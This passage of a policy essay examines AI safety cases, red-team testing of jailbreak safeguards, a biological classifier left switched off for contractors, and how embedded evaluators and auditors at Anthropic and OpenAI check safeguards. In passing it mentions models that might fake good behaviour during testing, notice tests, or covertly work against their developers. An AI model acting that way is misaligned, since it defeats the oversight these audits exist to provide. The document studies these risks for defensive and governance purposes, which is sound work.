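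The claim about the tested safeguards has a defeater that is easier to overlook. In the paper's example, the developer patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, it also patches after every three successful requests. Clymer and colleagues call this conservative because experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. But an attacker who saves answers for later could collect 90 in a day from the real product, while a red-teamer would get three before the patch. The test would then make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer could answer this by repeating the test without the extra patches, or by showing that answers collected in bulk are of little use.

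Two absence claims support the assumption that the model behaves the same in tests and in use. The first is that language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That claim relies on research from 2024 and is now weaker, because the AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models were becoming harder to oversee. The second is that a misaligned model's goals would be unlikely to include helping a novice make a weapon. This doesn't depend on how capable the model is and still seems reasonable. A developer could check the assumption more directly by comparing the model's answers to similar requests from red-teamers and from real users.

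The main defeater for the uplift model is that the experts misjudged both the laboratory trial of novices and AI's progress in virology. Experimental data would be a better answer to this than another panel of experts.

The evidence that the developer will respond within one month is its policy of doing so. A policy shows only what the developer intends, and Anthropic took longer to fix jailbreaks than it intended. A record of how long the developer took to notice and correct past problems, along with the results of unannounced drills, would be better evidence.

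The paper also gives two different versions of this claim. In its summary, the month begins when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full tree, it begins when the developer finds risk above the threshold, so the developer could keep its promise while the top claim was false for a month. The second version is probably a slip, because the paper's policy requires action before the risk gets that high, but a reviewer can catch it only because the claim is written out.

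The last claim, that the safeguards stay in place, would fail if someone stole the model's weights. In February, Anthropic judged that its security made theft difficult for most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that judgment. A novice could benefit if such a thief published the model, which Anthropic thought unlikely. Attempts by outside specialists to break into the company's systems would provide some evidence about the risk of theft, but none about whether the company had switched off safeguards itself.

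### A safeguard that was sound but not applied everywhere

Suppose Anthropic had used this tree in February 2026, when its classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms. The attack tests might have been accurate and the classifiers as robust as the company believed. But the contractors' traffic had no classifiers, so two of the tree's claims would have been false: that the tested safeguards were no stronger than those in use, and that the safeguards stay in place.

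Both answers assume that the safety case covers contractors. Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case for an assistant that people use through an API. If Anthropic had limited its case to customers in the same way, it would have left out about 50,000 contractors, and both claims could still have been true. The mistake would then have been in the scope of the top claim, because readers would have taken a conclusion about customers to be about the model.

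A reviewer probably would not have found the problem by reading the tree. Its evidence for the last claim concerns outsiders who might remove the safeguards, but an internal setting had switched the safeguards off. The February report listed people who could use the models without classifiers, who numbered at most just over 10,000, excluding the government product. It left out the contractors, who were nearly five times as numerous.

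A reviewer who knew how companies train models could still have asked to see Anthropic's inventory of its models and a list of everyone with access, including staff and vendors. But the answer might have come from people who believed the classifiers were on, so the reviewer would probably have needed to ask for proof, such as the result of a completeness check.

The tree should therefore include a separate claim that every route to the model either has the safeguards or has an approved exemption. In GSN, a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has yet supported. A diamond under that claim in February would have made the missing support easy to see.

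### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can fail badly, as one did for the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230. In 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently drawn up its safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, and a careful one would have prevented the accident. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

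The aircraft's record of close to 30 years was misleading because the aircraft had changed, and no AI model has a record that long. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks of several modifications, including the one for air-to-air refuelling. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says that earlier incidents should also have served as warnings. A developer makes the same mistake if it treats a predecessor's clean record as strong evidence about a model it has trained differently.

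The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees. Human Factors 101 adds that it gave people a false sense of security and took resources away from managing safety. The Nimrod team would probably have done better to skip the safety case and spend the same money on inspecting the aircraft.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the inquiry found problems in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, not just the Nimrod's, starting with "bureaucratic length". Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, made 84 recommendations. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that many of them concerned clearer responsibility and simpler processes, and that the government accepted almost all of them. The government also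 created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, lists this among the inquiry's most significant results.

Haddon-Cave did not conclude that safety cases were useless. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, he compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, a rational exercise that can be tedious or rewarding depending on a person's attitude (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

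### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Safety cases are recognised as good practice in Britain, and most practitioners consider them effective. But Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work and noted that such evidence is hard to produce.

One reason is that disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases cut the rate by half. Over the next thirty years, the chance of having at most one disaster would rise from 20% to 56%. Thirty years of disaster records would therefore be only weak evidence for or against safety cases.

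Industries also tend to adopt safety cases alongside other reforms. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but operators and regulators changed much else in response. Even if accidents then became less common, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

The Nimrod inquiry offers a different kind of evidence, because investigators could compare the safety case with the aircraft. They established that the safety case had missed detectable dangers. This is good evidence that a safety case can fail, but it doesn't show how often others succeed, because such inquiries are held only after accidents.

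### Criticisms and replies

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. The Nimrod team's assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is an extreme example. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries that writing safety cases would affect researchers in this way. But Joshua Clymer says that working on safety cases improved his understanding of the risks, for instance by making him think about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

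Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether anyone is assigned to attack the case. Anthropic tried an unusual version of such a review with its August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model reported that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also found that a mechanism for excluding certain data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment.

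Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. It released the report without addressing the first two in more detail, though it said it would have liked more time to do so. A Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models is far from independent, as the model pointed out. Still, with very little effort, the exercise found specific problems that outside readers could not have found.

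Finding a defeater is of little use if the conclusion stays the same regardless. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections in the August report, then proceeds as if it hadn't. The report lists four limitations of Anthropic's misalignment argument, including that models may have stronger covert abilities, or notice tests more often, than the company believes. Anthropic did choose a more cautious rating because of its general uncertainty, though senior staff disagreed about that decision. But readers would learn more if the company stated how much each unresolved doubt lowered its confidence in a particular claim.

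Without such statements, small doubts can add up unnoticed. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each of the nine claims in the table. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all nine are true is only 63%. Depending on how the doubts are related, it could be from 55% to 95%. One false claim wouldn't necessarily lead to a disaster, because other claims may have a wide margin. But the developer can't infer confidence in the conclusion from confidence in each step without doing this calculation, at least roughly. The percentages are judgements, and a made-up 95% is no better than the word "likely". They are useful mainly because they show reviewers which claims to discuss, such as one that one reviewer puts at 95% and another at 60%.

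Independent challenge is the usual protection against false confidence. It worked in May, when METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the argument for it. A reviewer who looked only at the conclusion would have had no reason to object. But appointing an independent adviser is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case had one too.

The effort of writing a safety case is a more serious problem for AI than for aircraft. An air force may fly the same type of plane for decades, whereas an AI developer would have replaced its models many times in the four years the Nimrod document took. The August report and its accompanying material already run to 186 pages by Mowshowitz's count. Clymer and colleagues suggest simpler versions of their case that use more pessimistic assumptions, although a developer that is too pessimistic will raise false alarms. Developers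 can also reuse parts of a case, provided someone checks that those parts haven't changed.

### Keeping a case up to date

Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as a continuing process, not a one-time certificate. In their example, the red team keeps working after release, and each result goes into the uplift model.

In the invented example from the section on risk estimates, halving the delay raised the uplift from 0.13 to 0.61 percentage points. If the developer had set its limit at 0.3 points and a new technique halved the delay, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. A safety case written only for the release date would still give the uplift as 0.13 points.

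The same approach could work for claims that don't feed into a calculation. In February, Anthropic listed developments it was watching for, such as a change in how long attackers need access to a model, or signs that jailbreaks had become worth more than its bounty paid. Most entries on the published list don't include a threshold at which the change would overturn the argument. A developer could set these thresholds in advance, for example by deciding that two consecutive fixes taking more than a month each would count against the claim that it responds in time.

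Continually updating a safety case helps only with claims that someone is measuring. On the human feedback platforms, a safety case linked to the classifiers' logs would have shown no problem for eleven months, because the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off their logs.

### Whether AI developers should make them a priority

Greenblatt doubts that AI companies could make a highly reliable safety case for much more powerful systems within the next few years. They would need far better security and stronger protection against models that scheme against their developers. He also thinks a company that couldn't make the case probably wouldn't slow down voluntarily. So he would rather researchers looked for clear evidence of danger, and he worries about tests that could support a safety case but would change nobody's plans if the results were bad. Buck Shlegeris, also of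 Redwood Research, argues that safety researchers spend too much time on situations in which companies or governments are willing to accept burdensome measures.

Clymer is more optimistic about misuse. He thinks developers could already make a strong case that their safeguards control it, using long red-teaming exercises, searches of black markets and quick repairs. But he thinks publishing a full safety case is more work than it is worth, and would rather companies report the risks they observe without having to prove that a system is safe.

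Buhl and colleagues see flexibility as an advantage of safety cases over fixed rules for regulators, because the developer has to find the right evidence for its own system. But fixed rules are more transparent, easier to enforce and cheaper to follow. A safety case also needs a reader with enough expertise to reject it, and few governments have many such people.

Safety cases and risk reports differ less in practice than this debate suggests. Anthropic calls its August document a risk report, yet its section on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, most with evidence or smaller claims beneath them. A developer can use that structure without having to conclude that the risk is low. If the evidence for one claim is too weak, the developer can publish the whole argument with that claim marked as unsupported, and readers will know what to ask about before the next release.

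## Outside reviewers and auditors: what they can see and what they can vouch for

Readers of a published safety argument can question its weak claims but usually can't check the answers, because the logs, settings and unreleased models are confidential. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of this information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows it to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. How much those conclusions support a safeguard argument depends on what the evaluators did.

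### Four kinds of outside work

Outsiders can test a model, review the developer's argument, audit whether a safeguard operated, or certify the company's management system. The table uses a classifier against biological misuse as the example.

| Activity | What the outsiders do | What a reader can conclude about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attack the model or measure its abilities | Whether people with a certain skill and a certain amount of time got past the version they attacked |
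| Reviewing an argument | Read the developer's case and the evidence behind it | Whether the conclusion follows, if the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Auditing operation | Compare logs, settings and samples with agreed criteria | Whether the classifier ran on the traffic in scope, and when it didn't |
| Certifying a management system | Check that the company has procedures for managing risk and follows them | Whether somebody is responsible for the classifier and reviews it |

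Certifiers work from standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company could keep such a certificate while a classifier was off in one product, because certifiers sample procedures and don't count unprotected conversations. The certificate is a reason to expect that somebody will eventually correct a fault, but very weak evidence that no fault exists now.

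Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. A red team attacking the public product then would have met a working classifier, and a reviewer reading the February report would have found no mention of the platforms. An auditor could have found the gap with a completeness check, but only if the audit covered those platforms.

Until recently, the outside work AI companies paid for was mostly testing and review. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds: independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on tasks from their own field. OpenAI used the second kind when it further trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers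 to criticise its methods and results. It published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Such a review can greatly improve an experiment, but none of the three kinds of work would establish whether a safeguard ran all year.

By September 2026 OpenAI was also asking for something closer to an audit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to check whether its teams had followed the conditions in their own safety cases, and to test whether its safeguards resist jailbreaks and prevent uplift in biology and cybersecurity.

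### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and give a positive opinion, for example that a control operated effectively. For limited assurance, they do less work, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the control had failed. Professional standards don't attach a percentage to either level. Auditors never promise certainty, because they work from samples and people may deceive them.

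A limited assurance conclusion, like a search of black markets that finds no jailbreaks, is reassuring only to the extent that the work behind it would have revealed a problem. If an auditor had asked Anthropic's staff in February whether the classifiers covered all the necessary traffic, the staff would probably have sincerely said yes, and nothing would have come to the auditor's attention.

### One date or a whole period

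An audit report must also state the date or period its conclusion covers. Technology companies often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls, as of a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, commonly six or twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively during that period. It also lists the accountant's tests and any failures they found.

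Suppose a classifier is off from 3 to 20 March. A Type 1 report dated 31 March could correctly describe it as well designed. A Type 2 report for January to June should list the failure, even though the company fixed it in March. Both types normally give reasonable assurance, so the accountant is equally confident in each but answers a different question. A safeguard argument needs the Type 2 report because an attacker can use the model on any day.

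Even a Type 2 report, like a safety case, can be too narrow in scope, because the company writes the system description and the accountant examines the controls within it. If Anthropic had described only its customer products, an accountant could have tested every control for a year and found no exceptions. A careful accountant would ask what the description left out, but would need some independent way to find out.

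The outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't give assurance in either sense. When METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, it was judging an argument. Its statement sounded like a positive audit opinion, but METR had not tested whether a list of safeguards had operated throughout a period.

### What an auditor of a safeguard would need

An auditor needs criteria before starting. For example, a company might require that the classifier check every answer unless the user has an approved exemption, and that staff restore a failed classifier or suspend access within 24 hours. Without an agreed rule like this, an auditor who finds a 17-day failure can report it but can't say whether the company met its standard.

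The auditor also needs an inventory of every route by which anyone can reach the model, including public products, cloud services, contractors' platforms, internal tools and test environments. Sampling is a poor way to check them. If a company has 40 routes and one has no classifier, an auditor who picks ten at random has only a 25% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 38, so checking all 40 adds little work. The inventory should come from records that would include a route even if the safety team had forgotten it, such as bills for computing power or lists of active access keys.

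To check completeness, the auditor needs separate logs of the model's answers and the classifier's decisions. A history of settings is just as important because it shows when someone changed a safeguard and who approved the change. In Anthropic's case, that history should have shown the exemption and its start date, even though the classifiers' own log was off.

Finally, an auditor needs authority to test a safeguard without asking the team responsible for it. On days the auditor chooses, they could use every route, including a contractor's account, to enter a harmless prompt that the classifier should block. The company would have to protect real users' conversations and make sure its security staff didn't mistake the auditor for an attacker, but banks and software companies already manage similar tests.

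People who only attack a finished model can't do most of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for signs of scheming against their developers, therefore wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

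### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving it to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

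On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company on more limited terms. OpenAI can redact confidential information in their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | Team and time | Subject | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | No veto by Anthropic, which can require some redactions |
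| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect misaligned behaviour | No published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitors | METR sets priorities within the agreed access for the first assessment |
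| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These evaluators do different kinds of work. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI find and fix problems in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Apollo's work is closer to an audit, because it will examine claims such as the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. As the companies describe them, none of the four assignments is an audit of whether OpenAI's biological classifiers run on all its public traffic.

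The nonprofit research lab Transluce published unusually detailed terms for its access to OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a few models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. They may request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

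In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the programme's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

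OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but the restrictions affect what the pilot can find. Formal documents describe how people expect a safeguard to work, while engineers might mention in messages to each other that it has stopped working. The Claude model that found omissions in Anthropic's August report had access to such messages.

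### Who pays

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. In 2025, OpenAI's general policy was to offer compensation to every outside assessor, though some declined it, and it never made payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please it.

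Anthropic pays Accenture directly to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a shared fund or the government, but said neither source existed yet. Accenture therefore has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Its work may still be honest and useful, but readers should want to see the evidence behind its conclusions.

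### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, using the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord contained four commitments without dates. In December the administration and the companies agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

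| Due date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards that govern those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (a goal, not a firm promise) |

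The commitments are still voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Since the internal standards are due a month later, it may hire an auditor before anyone has written down what the auditor should check. That order could help, because an experienced auditor could point out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But if each company writes its own minimum standard, readers will learn less from a clean report on a company with weak standards than from a report with several exceptions on a company with strict ones.

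An opinion on a whole period will also take time. If the controls are in place on 31 January 2027 and an auditor tests them over the next six months, the period ends on 31 July. The auditor could report on the controls' design much sooner, and could examine older records if the companies kept them. But a report published in February 2027 that covered only the new controls couldn't show how they operated over six months.

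The word "auditor" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic said that the companies had pledged in the September accord to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company might count an organisation that spends a few weeks attacking its model. Such testing is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a safeguard operated. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that OpenAI's four agreements satisfy the accord, but he thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September.

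### Four proposed levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for telling weaker audits from stronger ones. At higher levels, auditors see more, take less on trust and cover more of the company. The last column below applies the levels to a classifier and is not part of the proposal.

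| Level | Evidence auditors rely on | What this could mean for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | Attack one product and accept the company's list of places where the classifier runs |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-level risks | Read logs and settings, interview staff and compare the list with other internal records |
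| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across the company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Rebuild the list and the traffic counts from raw records |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Obtain counts from equipment the company could not have secretly altered |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They also propose research and trials to develop methods for AAL-3 and AAL-4, which aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

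Extensive access in one area isn't enough to make an audit AAL-2. Transluce can read reasoning that the public never sees, but its pilot covers one set of tests. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2 because the access is broader. Neither would satisfy a reader who suspected the company of falsifying its records.

For the most likely failures, though, AAL-2 could be enough. Anthropic, for example, didn't know about the gap on its feedback platforms. To find an honest mistake, an auditor needs to look in places the company hasn't, which is much easier than uncovering deception. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see records of how a company allocates computing power, and an auditor could use these to look for routes missing from the inventory.

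Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they remain valid, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. This would suit classifiers well. For example, a July audit opinion on Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards should have lapsed when Anthropic loosened them in August. They propose combining periodic audits with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of settings, so that customers don't have to rely on a report about an earlier version of the product.

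### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

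Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor away. He is right about the difference in authority. METR can publish a damaging finding, which may harm the company, but it can't order Anthropic to switch off a model.

METR's record is some evidence that it is independent, but only partial evidence. It rejected much of Anthropic's February argument about automated research, and in November it thought the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. Still, in its reviews of Anthropic's arguments about sabotage and automated research, METR agreed each time that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. Those ratings may well have been right, but METR has not yet shown what it would do if it thought a major release was too dangerous.

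Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, wait before moving between an AI company and an audit role, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can legitimately screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but an outside body could apply the same tests without letting the company reject a troublesome examiner.

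The proposal for assurance levels has its own conflict of interest. Its co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits and could benefit if governments or customers required them. People with auditing experience are the obvious ones to design the levels, and not every co-author endorses every claim, but the conflict is another reason for someone else to set the final standard.

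### Expertise is scarce

An independent auditor also has to understand the system. A financial auditor can test whether a log is complete but may not recognise a dangerous biological answer, and a virologist may not know how software routes traffic past a classifier. Few organisations have both kinds of expertise. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything its methods miss could affect the public's view of two leading developers.

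Companies can respond by hiring several evaluators. OpenAI has divided its first assessments by expertise, and Anthropic was in early discussions with more organisations in October, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, and that the industry accredit them by speciality. Someone must then be responsible for the overall assessment, because several narrow reports can all leave out the same platform.

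The shortage of experts may be less serious than it looks for checking whether a safeguard was running. Much of that work is reconciling lists, reading histories of settings and sampling records, which ordinary technology auditors already do. Experts are more necessary for judging whether a classifier blocks the right content and whether a red team was good enough.

### What evaluators may publish

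Secrecy limits what even an evaluator with excellent access can publish. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

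That right matters because it at least lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion. Redactions mattered less in METR's study of internal AI agents at four companies earlier in the year. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the material the companies had redacted was not important to its conclusions.

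OpenAI's terms have become less restrictive since 2025, when its contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Apollo Research says that OpenAI may now ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The public report could still omit a problem that OpenAI employees mention to Apollo, because Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

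Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a serious problem, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

Evaluators also have to consider when to publish. OpenAI's principles give companies time to fix problems first, which is sensible for a working jailbreak. But the report should still include the problem after it is fixed. A reader who wants to know how a safeguard operated last year needs to know about the 17 days when it was off, as well as that it now works.

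In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing for herself, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says this lets other companies copy good practices, brings in scientists with different incentives, and makes it easier to spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies they evaluate. Companies reply that some evidence would help attackers or competitors. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence. A successful jailbreak is dangerous to publish, and details of a training method may be valuable to a rival. But the share of last quarter's traffic that a classifier checked, or the number of days it was off, would reveal little to attackers or competitors once the company had fixed the gap in coverage.

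### Auditing without agreed criteria

Cotra also doubts that evaluators should verify companies' claims yet. She argues that claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She therefore thinks evaluators should investigate open questions as scientists do. If they audit too early, they may confirm that a company followed a procedure without learning whether the procedure makes anyone safer.

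Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims, drawing on audits in other high-stakes industries. OpenAI's definition of a safety claim would help, because it requires a specific assertion that evidence can test and a statement of the assertion's assumptions, its limits, and the risks and conditions it covers. A company that has to write such a claim may find that it doesn't know whether the claim is true.

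The two approaches suit different safeguards. Cotra's objection is strong for the claim that a model has no hidden goals, because nobody has a reliable test for that. It is much weaker for the claim that, between January and June, a biological classifier checked every answer to users without an exemption. An auditor could test that claim with existing methods, even while scientists disagree about how much the blocked answers would have helped an attacker. The auditor would still need someone to decide how many unchecked answers, or how many days without the classifier, are too many.

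## Standards and laws: how much evidence is enough

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have all written rules about how much protection is enough, but few of the rules contain a number that an auditor could check. The rules also differ in what a developer has to prove. Some require only that a safeguard exists, or that somebody tests it, so a classifier that anyone can defeat could satisfy them. Stricter rules require the developer to show that the safeguard works, or that it keeps the residual risk below a stated level.

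*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed of these rules. Developers can follow its Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. California has a law called SB 53, and New York has the RAISE Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own policies on catastrophic risk. Two international standards are also relevant: ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, and IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants.

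| Document | Must a safeguard exist? | Must somebody test it? | Must the developer show that it works? | Must it keep residual risk below a stated level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | Yes, including under attack | Yes, to a regulator | Yes, but the developer sets the level |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework promises one | Only as that framework provides | No | No |
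| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No | No |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Yes, if the model is dangerous without one | In effect | Yes, by a "strong argument" | Yes, in words |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes, above a capability threshold | Yes | Yes, to the company's leaders | Yes, in words |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Yes, above a capability threshold | Yes | Yes, to a company body | Yes, in words |
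| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the organisation's own risk assessment calls for one | The organisation must check its management system | Not for a particular safeguard | No |
| IEC 61508 | Yes, if the hazard analysis calls for one | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a numerical failure target |

### The EU Code

Under the Code, a developer must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

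That decision must include a safety margin for abilities that testers missed or that the model gains later, which are the main reasons an absence argument fails. The margin must also allow for people circumventing, deactivating or subverting the safeguards, which would undermine a safeguard argument.

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks. The more a release depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. The developer has to consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got past it or switched it off, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. A bounty in which nobody finds a jailbreak answers only some of these questions.

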